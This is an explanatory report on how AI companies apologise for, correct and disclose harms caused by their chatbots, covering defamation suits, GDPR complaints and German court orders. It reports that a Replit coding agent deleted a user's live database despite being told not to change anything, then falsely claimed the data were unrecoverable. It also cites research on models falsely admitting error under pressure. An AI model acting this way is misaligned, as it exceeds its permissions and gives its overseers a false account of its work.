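OpenAI has probably changed how it refers users to the police, but nobody outside the company can tell by how much. On 30 October it announced that it had made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and no breakdown by country. The total therefore doesn't show how many of the cases were Canadian, if any, or whether the promised review of old cases led to any reports.

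The date of the change is also unclear. O'Leary wrote in February that OpenAI had brought in outside experts "several months ago", which suggests that at least some of the reform came before the shooting. Global News asked when the new criteria took effect and got no answer. If they were already in effect while Van Rootselaar was using her second account, they did not help, because OpenAI had not noticed the account.

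One referral that OpenAI cited as a success led to an arrest in Brazil. The company gave the FBI information about a farmer who had allegedly discussed killing his eight-year-old son, and the FBI passed it to the Brazilian government. The man spent 54 days in custody. He denies guilt, and his lawyer complains that investigators received his messages without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved a child. It also shows why the threshold for referrals is hard to set, since a lower one will lead police to investigate more innocent people.

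Better criteria help little if nobody reads the conversations in time. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" of reviewers who could not keep up with the disturbing material they had to check.

In October OpenAI went further than it had in February, saying that ChatGPT would give all users less detail about past mass attacks and would be able to end conversations with people fixated on violence (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). OpenAI may pause an account after repeated cases. These changes go part of the way towards meeting the families' lawyers' demand in April that ChatGPT stop engaging with users about violence at all. Sharma had said in September that OpenAI had taken no meaningful steps.

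More evidence should come in early 2027, when OpenAI plans to publish the first of its six-monthly safety reports. OpenAI will decide what the reports contain. The Canadian law professor Michael Geist (2026) argued in March that the law should require yearly totals of disclosures to police, which would at least make the years comparable.

### Robby Starbuck and Meta

Robby Starbuck is an American activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes. In August 2024, while he was criticising the motorcycle maker Harley-Davidson, a dealership posted a screenshot in which Meta AI, the chatbot made by Facebook's owner, falsely placed him at the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. He was in Tennessee that day. Starbuck's complaint says he told Meta about the error, but the chatbot kept producing false claims about him for months, including that he had a criminal record. Meta eventually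 blocked written answers about him, but the complaint says the voice version kept repeating the accusation.

Starbuck sued Meta in Delaware for more than $5 million on 29 April 2025. The next day Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, apologised to him on X. Kaplan called the chatbot's answers "unacceptable" and said Meta was sorry for them and for a fix that had not dealt with the underlying problem. He promised to find out what had gone wrong. Starbuck replied that the apology had come too late.

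The text of Kaplan's apology was better than Altman's. He addressed the injured man by name and admitted that Meta had failed with both the false answers and the repair. Its weakness was the timing. Meta had almost nine months to apologize but did so only within about a day of being sued.

The case ended that August, before any court had ruled on whether Meta was liable. Starbuck became an adviser to the company on political bias in its AI, and the two sides announced that they would work together to reduce bias and hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up). They did not disclose whether Meta had paid him.

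Meta's agreement with Starbuck did very little for other people whom Meta AI had defamed. The public announcement included no way for them to report false answers, no duty to look for other victims and no outside check on accuracy. They could not enforce the private contract, and it set no precedent for their own cases. They might benefit if the chatbot now makes fewer things up, but political bias is a different problem from a false criminal record. A nurse or plumber whom the chatbot falsely described as a criminal would also have had less bargaining power than Starbuck, who had a large online following and whose complaints had already led several big companies to change their policies. Meta also had no control over other companies' models. In October 2025, Starbuck sued Google over false statements he said its AI had made about him.

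### A faster apology

In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was using the agent to build an application. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives, and Lemkin had told the agent not to change anything without permission. He received an apology within days. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly called the deletion unacceptable, offered a refund and announced a technical change to separate test work from live data.

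| | OpenAI to Tumbler Ridge | Meta to Starbuck | Replit to Lemkin |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company admitted | Not alerting police | False answers and a failed fix | A deletion that should not have been possible |
| Who apologised | Chief executive | Chief global affairs officer | Chief executive |
| Delay | Ten weeks after the shooting | Almost nine months after the first complaint | Days |
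| What came with it | A general commitment; specific reforms went to a minister | A promise to investigate; later an adviser's role | A refund, an investigation and a product change |
| Response | A victim's mother rejected it; more lawsuits | "Too late"; settlement after three months | Lemkin welcomed the changes |

Replit's apology was the quickest, the most specific and the best received. But Lemkin was able to recover the data he had lost, and no apology could have done as much for the families in Tumbler Ridge. Starbuck's case is a fairer comparison, because Meta, like Replit, could have fixed the fault and apologised in the same week.

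### Apologies ordered by courts

The clearest examples of courts ordering AI companies to apologise come from the Beijing Internet Court, which handles online disputes. The three cases below concern the use of someone's identity, not false statements by a chatbot.

In the April 2024 case, the voice actor had recorded audiobooks for a media company, which let a software company use the recordings to build a text-to-speech product. Another company then bought access to the product for its app. The court held that an AI-generated voice is protected if listeners can still recognise the person behind it. It ordered the software company and the app's operator to apologise, and the software company and the media company to pay her 250,000 yuan. The app's operator did not have to pay because it had bought the product in good faith. A court can therefore order an apology from a company that owes no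 damages, although it is odd to require one from a company found not to be at fault.

In an earlier case, many users of an AI companion app had created companions with the name and picture of a well-known television host, and could list themselves as his relatives or romantic partners. The developer argued that the users had done this themselves. The court rejected this argument because the developer had designed the app for this purpose and its algorithm recommended the characters to other users. It ordered the company to apologise and pay about 200,000 yuan.

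In June 2024 the court published two rulings about a face-swapping app. The app's developer had used videos of two models and replaced the models' faces so that customers could insert their own. The court rejected the models' image rights claims because they were no longer recognisable, but it found that the developer had processed their faces without consent and ordered it to apologise in writing and compensate them.

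Neither Starbuck nor the people of Tumbler Ridge have had a court's finding of this kind.

### When a chatbot "apologises"

At the end of December 2025, users of X found that Grok, the chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI, would edit photographs of women and children to make them appear undressed. A message then appeared on Grok's account expressing deep regret for an image of two young girls in sexualised clothing. It described "a failure in safeguards" and said xAI was reviewing the matter. News outlets reported that Grok had apologised, and some presented the message as an official explanation.

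Grok produced the apology after a user asked for a heartfelt one that explained the incident, and nobody at xAI seems to have written it. When another user asked for a defiant refusal to apologise, Grok wrote that too, telling people who were upset about "just pixels" to log off. The technology site Ars Technica pointed out that a system that will write either message on request has not expressed regret by writing the apology.

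Reporters had some excuse for treating the generated text as a company statement. xAI answered their questions with an automatic message, "Legacy Media Lies", so the generated text was the closest thing they had to one. The company had also used the same account for a real apology. In July 2025, after Grok had praised Hitler, xAI wrote there that "we deeply apologize", traced the behaviour to a faulty update and described the repair. Readers could tell the two apart mainly by the pronoun, which was "I" in the generated message, and by looking up the request that had prompted it, which they could not see in a shared screenshot.

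Headlines about an apology from Grok helped xAI by giving the false impression that somebody had taken responsibility, when the company had neither apologised nor explained itself. In mid-January X announced that it would stop Grok from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

The philosopher J. L. Austin's *How to Do Things with Words* (1962) observes that saying "I apologise" performs an act, as saying "I promise" does. An insincere speaker performs the act defectively, but if the speaker is the wrong person to perform it, as when a passer-by tries to name somebody else's ship, the act does not take place. On this view, even if Edmonds was right about Altman's letter, it was still an apology, though a defective one. Grok's message was not an apology, because Grok could not compensate the girls or alter its own safeguards, and no one could hold it to a promise.

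Generated apologies are also poor evidence that anything went wrong. For *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic asked chatbots factual questions and then challenged their correct answers. One early model, Claude 1.3, generated a false admission of error on 98% of questions. In Halperin's model, apologies like these are uninformative because the apologizer gives up nothing to make them. Newer models may be less likely to back down when challenged, but the Grok messages show the same problem in a different form.

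The explanations that come with these apologies can also be false. After deleting Lemkin's database, Replit's agent produced a confession to a "catastrophic failure" and stated that he could not get the data back, but he was able to recover it. Anyone who relied on the confession as an incident report might have given up on the data.

Courts have begun to decide when a chatbot's words count as the company's. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's mistake about a refund and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. In a case that became public in January 2026, the Hangzhou Internet Court ruled that an AI system is not a legal person and that a chatbot's offer did not bind the company. The chatbot had given a user false information about a university and offered 100,000 yuan if the information turned out to be wrong.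 The two decisions are compatible because a company can be liable for harm caused by its chatbot's words without having made every promise in them. By the same reasoning, a company has not apologised merely because its chatbot generated an apology.

A company could still adopt a chatbot's apology as its own. Executives often sign letters that someone else drafted, and a company that published Grok's text under its own name would have apologised. People may still object to how the apology was written. In February 2023 an office at Vanderbilt University sent students a message of consolation about a mass shooting at another university, with a note at the end crediting ChatGPT. Students were offended, and the office apologised for the message. Edmonds made a similar complaint when she accused Altman of doing the same, though she had no such note as evidence. She thought that the man responsible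 had not taken the trouble to find his own words.

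## Correcting false statements that AI systems make about people

An apology does not change what a chatbot produces for the next person who asks. The developer has to correct the output separately, and there is usually no file where they can find and replace the false statement.

### Why there is no record to correct

A bank stores a customer's birth date in one field of one record. If the date is wrong, a clerk can overwrite it, and everyone who opens the record afterwards sees the right date.

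The language model behind a chatbot has no such field. When someone asks a question, the model uses its weights to calculate a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that could begin the answer. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. The weights make some birth dates more likely than others, but there is no record of a date until the software generates one. The next person who asks triggers a new calculation and may see a different date.

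Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role and no criminal record, asked ChatGPT who he was. According to the complaint that the Austrian privacy group noyb (2025) filed for him, the answer described him as the father of two boys, aged 7 and 10, who were found dead in a pond near their home in Trondheim. He had supposedly been sentenced to 21 years in prison for murdering them and trying to murder a third son. Holmen comes from Trondheim and has three sons, and the age gap between the boys in the story was close to a real gap between his sons, but the rest was false. A model can generate such a story even if nobody wrote it, because the training data contain many reports about other crimes.

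The software usually makes its choice of words partly at random, so a falsehood may appear in some answers and not in others. If each answer has a probability p of containing it, the chance that at least one of n answers does is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose the probability p that a system gives the false answer is one in a thousand. A regulator who asks the question 100 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing that answer, but if 10,000 users ask it, at least one will almost certainly get it. This calculation treats the answers as independent, and in practice a small change in the question can change p considerably, but a few test answers without the false statement are still weak evidence that a developer has fixed anything.

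Some copies of false statements persist. Holmen's conversation remained at its link after OpenAI changed the product. A chatbot that replies in public, as Grok does on X, leaves posts that anyone can read and the operator can delete. Deleting these copies does not change the model's weights.

### Four ways to fix an answer

| Fix | What it repairs | What it can break | How the falsehood can return |
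|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter | Blocks a name or claim quickly | True statements about the person, and about namesakes | Another spelling or language, or a product without the filter |
| Supplying correct text with the question | Answers for which the system finds and uses the text | Little, if the text is right | The search misses the text, or the model garbles it |
| Editing the weights | One association, across many wordings | Neighbouring facts | Related questions that the edit did not reach; the next model |
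| Retraining | Behaviour learned from a false source, or a habit of guessing | Other behaviour, at a high cost | The new model makes the same guess, or new data repeat the claim |

An output filter is the quickest and crudest fix. In 2023 Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT had produced answers in which he went to prison for bribery that he had in fact helped to expose. By late 2024, Ars Technica reported, ChatGPT was breaking off its answers whenever his name was about to appear. This stopped the libel, but it also blocked the true account of what he had done and any answer that named another Brian Hood. A developer can build a narrower filter by using a second model to check each answer for one particular accusation, but that model will also make mistakes. Filters also cover only the products to which the developer attaches them, which may be why Meta's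 voice assistant kept producing accusations against Robby Starbuck after Meta had blocked the written answers.

Developers can also supply the model with correct text. Before the model answers, software searches the web or a store of documents and adds what it finds to the question, which makes the right words far more likely. OpenAI added web search to ChatGPT after Holmen's conversation, and noyb accepted that this might make the murder story less likely to recur. But search doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries at the top of its search results, already draw on web pages, and they have produced some of the most damaging falsehoods. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), James Keene, whose work as an FBI informant inspired the television series *Black Bird*, alleges that an Overview cited Wikipedia for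 a life sentence that the Wikipedia article did not mention.

Editing the weights comes closest to correcting a record. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treated one layer of a model as a lookup table in which a pattern of numbers k, standing for a subject, leads to another pattern v, standing for what the model associates with it. If W is the layer's matrix of weights, they looked for a new matrix W′ that would

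minimise ‖W′K − V‖ subject to W′k\* = v\*

The condition makes the chosen subject k\* lead to the new fact v\*, while the minimisation changes the other associations, K and V, as little as possible. With one such change they could make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. But in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) found that edited models often failed on questions that followed from the new fact, and that stating the fact in the prompt worked better. Both teams used models much smaller than today's. The method has a further weakness in Holmen's case, because it replaces one association with another and his story was probably never a stored association. An edit that removed the conviction might not change the model's answer about which prison he was in.

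Retraining can mean training the model again without a false document, which helps if that document was the source of the error. More often it means fine-tuning, a shorter round of extra training on chosen examples. A developer could fine-tune a model to answer that it has no information about Holmen or, more usefully, about private individuals in general. This addresses the cause of the made-up statements, but too much of it would make the chatbot also decline questions it could have answered correctly. Unlearning is a related approach. None of these changes carries over automatically to a model the developer later trains from scratch.

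For someone in Holmen's position, the best available protection is probably a narrow filter combined with reliable search results. Neither changes the model's weights, so both have to stay switched on.

### Accuracy under European data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, also applies in Norway. It binds "controllers", the organisations that decide why and how to use personal data. Article 5(1)(d) requires them to keep the data accurate and to take every reasonable step to erase or correct errors without delay. Article 16 gives people a right to have false data about them corrected. Article 17 gives them a right to have data erased on certain grounds, such as unlawful use, with exceptions that include freedom of expression. A controller normally has a month to respond to a request.

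Applying these rights to a chatbot requires deciding what counts as the inaccurate data. Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in a 2024 discussion paper that a language model does not store personal data, so people's rights apply to its inputs and outputs. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, was more cautious that December and said the answer depends on the model. If Hamburg is right, a reliable filter might satisfy the law, but if the weights hold someone's data, the developer may have to change the model.

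noyb raised the problem in a complaint in April 2024. ChatGPT had repeatedly produced a wrong birth date for a public figure, who asked OpenAI to correct or erase it. By noyb's account, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date. It could block information in response to certain prompts, such as the person's name, but only by blocking everything about that person. The complainant could therefore have a wrong birthday or disappear from ChatGPT, and public figures seldom want to disappear.

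The complaint has moved slowly. According to noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, the Austrian regulator attempted conciliation in May 2024. OpenAI then gave the complainant a reply about the data it held, which noyb thought incomplete. In September the regulator concluded that it could not decide the case alone. By January 2025 the case was with a complaint-handling unit of the Irish Data Protection Commission, because OpenAI's main European establishment is in Dublin. The log has no later entry, and the complaint was still pending 19 months after noyb filed it.

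noyb tried to keep Holmen's case out of Ireland. In March 2025 it filed with the Norwegian regulator against OpenAI's American company, arguing that the Dublin office had no real power over the model. It had found only 22 people on LinkedIn who worked there, most of them in sales and customer support, and suggested that OpenAI had opened the office to enjoy Ireland's "protection by inaction". The argument did not work. The Irish commission had become the lead authority by the end of June 2025, and noyb still listed the case as pending 20 months after filing, which takes it to late November 2026.

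Holmen first wrote to OpenAI himself and received a template answer. His complaint asks the regulator to make the company delete the defamatory output and fine-tune the model until it produces accurate results about him, and it also suggests a fine. noyb sees the company's warnings that output may be wrong as an admission that ChatGPT cannot meet the accuracy duty. Its lawyer argued, in a report carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, that a small warning about possible mistakes does not make up for spreading false information.

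Other regulators had looked at similar complaints before noyb filed its first. Cross-Border Data Forum lists investigations into ChatGPT in Spain, France, Germany and Poland. The Polish investigation followed a security researcher's complaint about invented details of his life. The GDPR gives individuals a clear right to accuracy, which they can exercise without paying legal fees, but neither of the two people noyb represents has received a decision yet.

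### The Munich judgment on AI Overviews

German civil courts have been much faster. In January 2026 a Munich publishing house found that Google's AI Overviews were describing it as a fraud. It sent Google a warning letter on 2 February and had a judgment by 28 May. The GDPR protects only human beings, so the publisher relied on a company's right under German law to protect its reputation.

The publisher runs an online shop called Verlagshaus24, and a subsidiary publishes books and magazines on technology and history under the name GeraMond. When someone typed the shop's name into Google, the search box suggested adding the German word for "scam". The resulting Overview began with "Yes" and described the business as known for dubious practices. According to the judgment of Munich Regional Court I (2026), the text linked the publisher to companies it had no connection with. The first source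 it cited was a law firm's warning about someone else, which did not mention the publisher.

Google first replied to the warning letter that it could not process complaints sent to that address. The publisher's lawyers used the online form instead, and Google asked for more information three weeks after the original letter. Before that request, on 10 February, a search had produced another Overview with much the same accusations. Later versions dropped them and included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

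Google argued that it only displayed other people's information and so, like an ordinary search engine, had to act only when somebody notified it of an obvious violation. The court disagreed because the Overview had evaluated and combined its sources into new statements, including some that none of the sources contained. Google alone controlled the system, and it could compare the output with the sources. The judges added that earlier courts had treated search engines leniently because people need them to use the internet, but people don't need AI Overviews for that. They also noted that the publisher would otherwise have nobody to sue, since no website had made the false claim.

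Google also argued that users know not to trust AI text blindly and can check the links. The court replied that a statement is not harmless just because further research could refute it. It compared the Overview to a newspaper's front page, where a headline can defame someone even if the article inside corrects it. The judges observed that the feature would not be of much use if users had to check every link. They also noted that the Overview itself gave no hint that it might be unreliable. Further explanations were behind a three-dot icon. The judgment therefore does not settle what effect a prominent warning in the text would have, although the front-page comparison suggests that it would have little.

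The court forbade Google to assert, or to spread assertions, that the publishing house

- carries on scams or dubious business practices, is known for them, or shows signs of them;
- has links to certain other companies, whose names the published text omits;
- lures customers into "subscription traps";
- relies on phone calls that never happened, or bills people unexpectedly after a call;
- keeps demanding payment from customers who have paid;
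- often changes its name and web addresses to make itself harder to identify;
- fails to unlock digital content that customers have bought;
- cannot be reached by phone and ignores letters.

A second order protects the subsidiary against all of these claims except the one about phone calls. In the official German text, LG München I (2026), each list ends with the words "wie nachfolgend dargestellt" ("as shown below") and a picture of the offending Overview. The ban therefore covers what Google displayed, though German courts generally extend such orders to later statements with the same essential content. The ban is not limited to Germany. The publisher lost on two points, including an alleged statement that it sold subscriptions unethically, because those words appeared in neither Overview.

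For each breach, the court can impose a fine of up to €250,000 or detain members of Google's management for up to six months. Any fine would go to the state. The publisher would have to notice the breach and ask the court to act. German courts also require fault before they fine anyone, so Google could argue that it had done everything reasonable to prevent a recurrence.

Finally, Google argued that a revision through machine learning had already removed the text. The court granted the injunction anyway, because Google had given no binding promise backed by a penalty and could not reliably rule out that its algorithms would produce the statements again.

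The order is a preliminary injunction, which protects the publisher until a court has fully examined the dispute. Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported on 12 June that Google would appeal, and no appeal ruling seems to have followed yet. Germany's highest civil court may address the issue first in a different case. According to Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, an appeal court in Hamm based a similar duty on unfair-competition law two weeks before the Munich judgment and allowed a further appeal.

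### The Hamburg order on Grok

A Hamburg court had already issued a shorter order against the operator of Grok's account on X. On 6 August 2025 Grok had given a user a list of German organisations that supposedly depended on state money. The list included Campact, a campaigning group, with a note that a high share of its funds came from the federal budget. Campact is funded by private donations, according to heise's *LG Hamburg*.

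LG Hamburg (2025) prohibited the claim on 23 September, seven weeks after the post, with the same maximum fine as in Munich. The company had a chance to respond but offered no evidence that the claim was true. The court held that the company had made Grok's statements its own by presenting them on the account. The judges thought users would not trust the statements any less for being written by software, and might trust them more because Grok's own output described its answers as based on facts.

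The post was still online when the court ruled, so part of the correction was as simple as deleting it. The order also covers repetition of the false statement. When heise tested Grok afterwards, Grok correctly answered that taxes do not fund Campact. This was only one test, and the order is preliminary, but the result suggests that xAI could change Grok's answer to one question fairly quickly.

### Why American courts rarely order a correction

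Most American states have retraction statutes, which limit the damages a claimant can win if the claimant never asked for a retraction or the publisher made one promptly, but do not compel anyone to retract. California's restricts claimants to their provable financial losses unless they demand a correction within 20 days of learning of the statement and the publisher fails to publish one about as prominently within three weeks. It covers news publications and broadcasters, and a chatbot company would struggle to qualify. A 2013 Texas law applies to publications of every kind. A correction counts under it only if it appears in the same medium or is likely to reach substantially the same audience, and nobody has worked out what that means for answers a chatbot gave to separate people in private.

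Judges are also reluctant to forbid speech, particularly before a trial. In 2007 California's Supreme Court allowed a ban on repeating a libel only after a trial had established that the statements were defamatory. In 2014 the Texas Supreme Court was stricter, holding in *Kinney v. Barnes* that a judge may order someone to take down statements found defamatory but may not forbid repeating them. That rule works for a web page, but a chatbot's answer usually leaves nothing public to take down, and the danger is that the chatbot will repeat the statement. A court might decide that generated text deserves less protection than a person's speech, as the Munich judges did when they remarked that an algorithm's opinion expresses nobody's conviction. Eugene Volokh, a scholar of free-speech law, expects American courts to analyse liability much as Munich did, but he writes in Reason's *Large Libel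 Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* that a temporary injunction would be harder to get.

In May 2025 a Georgia judge dismissed Mark Walters's defamation claim against OpenAI, in the first American ruling on the merits of such a case. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit in 2023, and the summary falsely accused Walters, a radio host, of embezzling from a gun-rights foundation. Eric Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025) lists three independent reasons for the decision. First, the journalist had seen the disclaimers and worked out within 90 minutes that the accusation was false, so a reasonable reader in his place would not have taken it as fact. Second, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was careless, let alone that it acted with "actual malice", which public figures must prove by showing that the defendant knew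 the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was. Third, Walters admitted that he had suffered no loss. He also could not claim punitive damages, because he had not asked for a retraction.

The case was too weak to show much about how stronger ones would fare. Goldman points out that if disclaimers were always enough, nobody could sue over a chatbot's false answer. Google made roughly that argument to a federal judge in Illinois in January 2026, saying that ordinary users would not believe AI Overviews conveyed facts, given the disclaimers, according to *Google* (Mealey's, 2026). But the appeal of the feature it was defending in Munich depends on people believing what they read there.

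American law is more useful once the injured person has complained. Volokh argues that a company could be liable, even under the actual malice standard, if it learns that its software keeps producing a specific falsehood and does not take prompt and reasonable steps to stop it. Two cases against Google may test this. Starbuck alleges that Google's systems kept defaming him after its executives and lawyers knew about the false statements. In July 2026 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss his suit. The opinion, published by Delaware Courts, relied on established defamation law and the generous reading that claimants get at that stage. Keene's suit also survived in part, in September. In October he filed an amended complaint alleging that false Overviews had continued into late September 2026, more than a year after he sued, including one that placed him in a North Carolina prison.

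If Volokh is right, a written complaint can have some of the effect of an injunction, because a company that ignores it risks a large damages award. But the company has an incentive to take the cheapest step that a jury would call reasonable, which will often be a filter on the claimant's name.

Few people in the United States have sued over false statements by AI systems. In June 2026, The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* counted the eighth and ninth American suits over defamatory AI output. In one of the earlier suits, Jeffery Battle sued Microsoft because Bing had mixed information about him with information about Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist. The court sent the case to arbitration, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*. Any correction he wins there may stay private.

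### Telling the people who read the false answer

Stopping an AI system from repeating a false statement protects future readers, but people who have already read that a publisher was a fraud, or that a neighbour had murdered his children, may still believe it. Newspapers deal with this by printing corrections where the same readers may see them. No court or regulator in these cases has ordered an AI company to tell earlier users that an answer about somebody was false.

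In Germany, the lack of court-ordered corrections is partly because nobody asked for them. The Munich publisher wanted an injunction, and the Hamburg order only forbids the claim. German law recognises a separate right to have a false statement of fact withdrawn or corrected, but courts seldom grant it in preliminary proceedings because a retraction is hard to undo. Deleting the Campact post would not inform people who had already seen it, although the company could have posted a correction beneath it on X. In heise's test, Grok's answer mentioned that misinformation about Campact was circulating but left out that Grok had spread some of it. Grok mentioned the court order only when heise asked about it. A Munich court did let the music-rights society GEMA publish part of the court's 2025 judgment against OpenAI in a newspaper, but that was a copyright case about song lyrics.

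Article 19 of the GDPR fits better. It requires a controller that rectifies or erases data to inform each recipient to whom it disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, and regulators can order it to do so. Holmen's complaint requests notice to "all the recipients of the output" in a heading, but the text beneath it requests only a temporary restriction on the use of his data. The Irish commission could still consider the issue of notice.

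A developer that stores conversations could probably find many of the recipients by searching for a name and the false claim. But the search would intrude on users' private chats, and each notice would repeat the accusation. Sometimes nobody needs to be notified. Holmen may be the only person who ever saw his story, and the one journalist who read the claim about Walters did not believe it.

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has a much stronger case for notice. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the company alleges that a Google AI Overview falsely reported that the state's attorney general had sued it, and that customers then cancelled contracts. It is seeking more than $100 million, and the case returned to state court in January 2026. Wolf River can write to the customers who cancelled, but a correction from Google would persuade more of them than a denial from the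 accused company. Wolf River cannot reach people who read the Overview and never called. Google may be able to identify some of them, at least among users who were signed in when they searched.

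## Making the harm public: published judgments, notices and incident reports

A letter from Google to the customers Wolf River lost would be one form of disclosure. Other forms reach different people, and the effect of a disclosure depends largely on who receives it.

| Audience | Usual form | What the recipients can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Published judgment or information campaign | Avoid the product, or recognise that the same thing happened to them |
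| The people harmed | Individual notice | Protect themselves, complain or sue |
| A regulator | Incident report | Investigate, warn others or order changes |
| The opposing party in a lawsuit | Records that a court makes the other side hand over | Prove the case and calculate the loss |

Telling one audience does not mean telling the others. A company can send a regulator a complete report while the injured person hears nothing.

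### GEMA v. Suno

In a single judgment on 31 July 2026, the Munich Regional Court ordered disclosure to an opposing party and to the public. The defendant, Suno, is an American company whose software turns short written requests into finished songs. The claimant, GEMA, manages the rights of more than 100,000 composers, lyricists and music publishers in Germany. It sued after Suno did not answer its requests for a licence. The case concerned versions 3.5 and 4 of Suno's generator and six works, including "Daddy Cool", "Forever Young" and the chorus of "Mambo No. 5".

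Suno had trained its models on millions of complete recordings, including these songs. To show that the models had kept the music, GEMA's staff and lawyers typed in the original lyrics, the title and a style such as "Latino Pop", without describing the melody, harmony or rhythm. They repeated each request between 4 and 176 times and chose the result that showed the copying most plainly. The judges found the resulting tunes recognisably similar to the originals. Since the melodies were not in the requests, the judges concluded that they must have come from the model, and that its weights therefore contained the songs.

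According to Conventus Law's analysis, Suno objected that GEMA had provoked the results with 338 requests and that its weights could not hold even 1% of the training data. The court answered that GEMA had claimed only that six songs were in the weights, and that repeating an identical request does not push a model towards a particular tune.

The judgment, LG München I (2026), forbids Suno to

- copy the songs in the United States in order to train a music model;
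- store them in Germany in a model's weights;
- offer the German public a model that contains them, or a song generator built on one;
- copy or make public altered versions like those GEMA had obtained.

The maximum penalties for a breach are the same as in the Munich case on AI Overviews. Suno could avoid the bans by buying a licence, which GEMA has said it is willing to sell.

The training took place in the United States, so the German judges applied American copyright law to it, including the American test for an injunction, which required them to consider whether money would be enough. They thought it would not, because damages could pay for past copying but nobody could predict how often the generator would output the songs in future. GEMA also could not know how many other users had already received a near-copy. A week earlier, the Delhi High Court had reached the opposite view in the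 news agency ANI's case against OpenAI. Herzog's *Recent Developments in IP Case Law on Generative AI (8th Update)* (2026) reports that the Indian court refused an interim injunction partly because ANI had once offered a licence for $7.5 million, which suggested that money could make up for any harm.

The court ordered disclosure because GEMA does not know how much it lost. Suno must give GEMA an orderly list showing how often and how extensively it committed the prohibited acts, and how much revenue it earned from them. For acts in Germany, the list must go back to 1 July 2023. It covers three of the songs and the "Mambo No. 5" chorus. GEMA had not asked for figures on "Forever Young" and "Big in Japan", whose third co-writer had not signed GEMA's agreement on AI uses.

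The court applied American copyright law to the copies made in America but followed German procedure, so GEMA risked having no right to such figures. An American claimant would get them through discovery, the stage before trial at which each side must hand over relevant records. German procedure has no equivalent. German copyright law gives the owner of a work a direct right to the information, but that law did not govern the American copies. The judges instead based GEMA's right to the figures on the general duty of good faith in Germany's Civil Code.

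The list will go only to GEMA, so that it can calculate the damages Suno owes. The publication order is for other songwriters, who will learn nothing from the list about their own work. GEMA may print the court's orders in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a national newspaper, at Suno's expense. The judgment specifies a quarter page in landscape format on page 3 of the weekend business section, within six weeks of the ruling becoming final. German copyright law allows this if the winner has a legitimate interest in publication. The court found that GEMA had one because the question of whether a model can infringe copyright affects every author whose work developers have used for training. Suno had not shown that the notice would harm it disproportionately.

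Those authors may not learn much from the notice. GEMA may publish only the operative part, which contains the orders without the reasons and identifies the songs by exhibit number. Unless GEMA can add the titles, readers will need another source to learn that one of the exhibits is "Daddy Cool". News reports on the day of the ruling probably informed more people than the quarter-page notice will.

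The notice could also take a long time to appear. Suno told Reuters that it disagreed with the ruling and would consider an appeal (*German court rules AI music firm Suno broke copyright rules*, 2026), which would keep the judgment from becoming final. The same court granted GEMA an identical notice against OpenAI in November 2025, in a judgment published by Gesetze Bayern (2025). OpenAI appealed, according to GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators*, and the appeal was still pending in August 2026. GEMA can get the list sooner, because it may enforce that order during an appeal if it puts up €70,000 as security in case it loses. Enforcing each of the four bans requires €150,000 in security.

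An appeal could cite a November 2025 ruling, noted by PPC Land, in which the High Court in London found that the image generator Stable Diffusion did not store copies of its training pictures in its weights. That case involved a different model and a different kind of evidence, however. Conventus Law notes that nobody knows whether American courts would enforce the ban on training, or whether the orders cover Suno's later versions.

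### Italy's information campaign

In March 2023 a bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily stopped OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. In April it offered to lift the ban if OpenAI met nine conditions. The last, set out in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), was a national information campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet by 15 May. The campaign had to tell Italians that OpenAI had probably used their data to train its models and that they could ask for deletion. OpenAI had to agree the contents with the Garante first.

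OpenAI did rather little. On the day of the deadline, the newspaper *La Repubblica* published an interview with its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, and OpenAI advertised in that paper and in *La Stampa*. It also put up a web page and proposed making an educational video with the Garante. The Garante had approved none of this in advance. OpenAI then offered radio and television messages. The Garante thought the plans were unlikely to reach enough people and refused to let OpenAI use its logo.

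In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million for several violations. More than a third of the fine, €5.68 million, was for failing to carry out the campaign properly, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). Only €320,000 was for failing to notify the Garante of the leak, which might have affected 440 Italian users. OpenAI had reported the leak, but to an authority that had no jurisdiction at the time.

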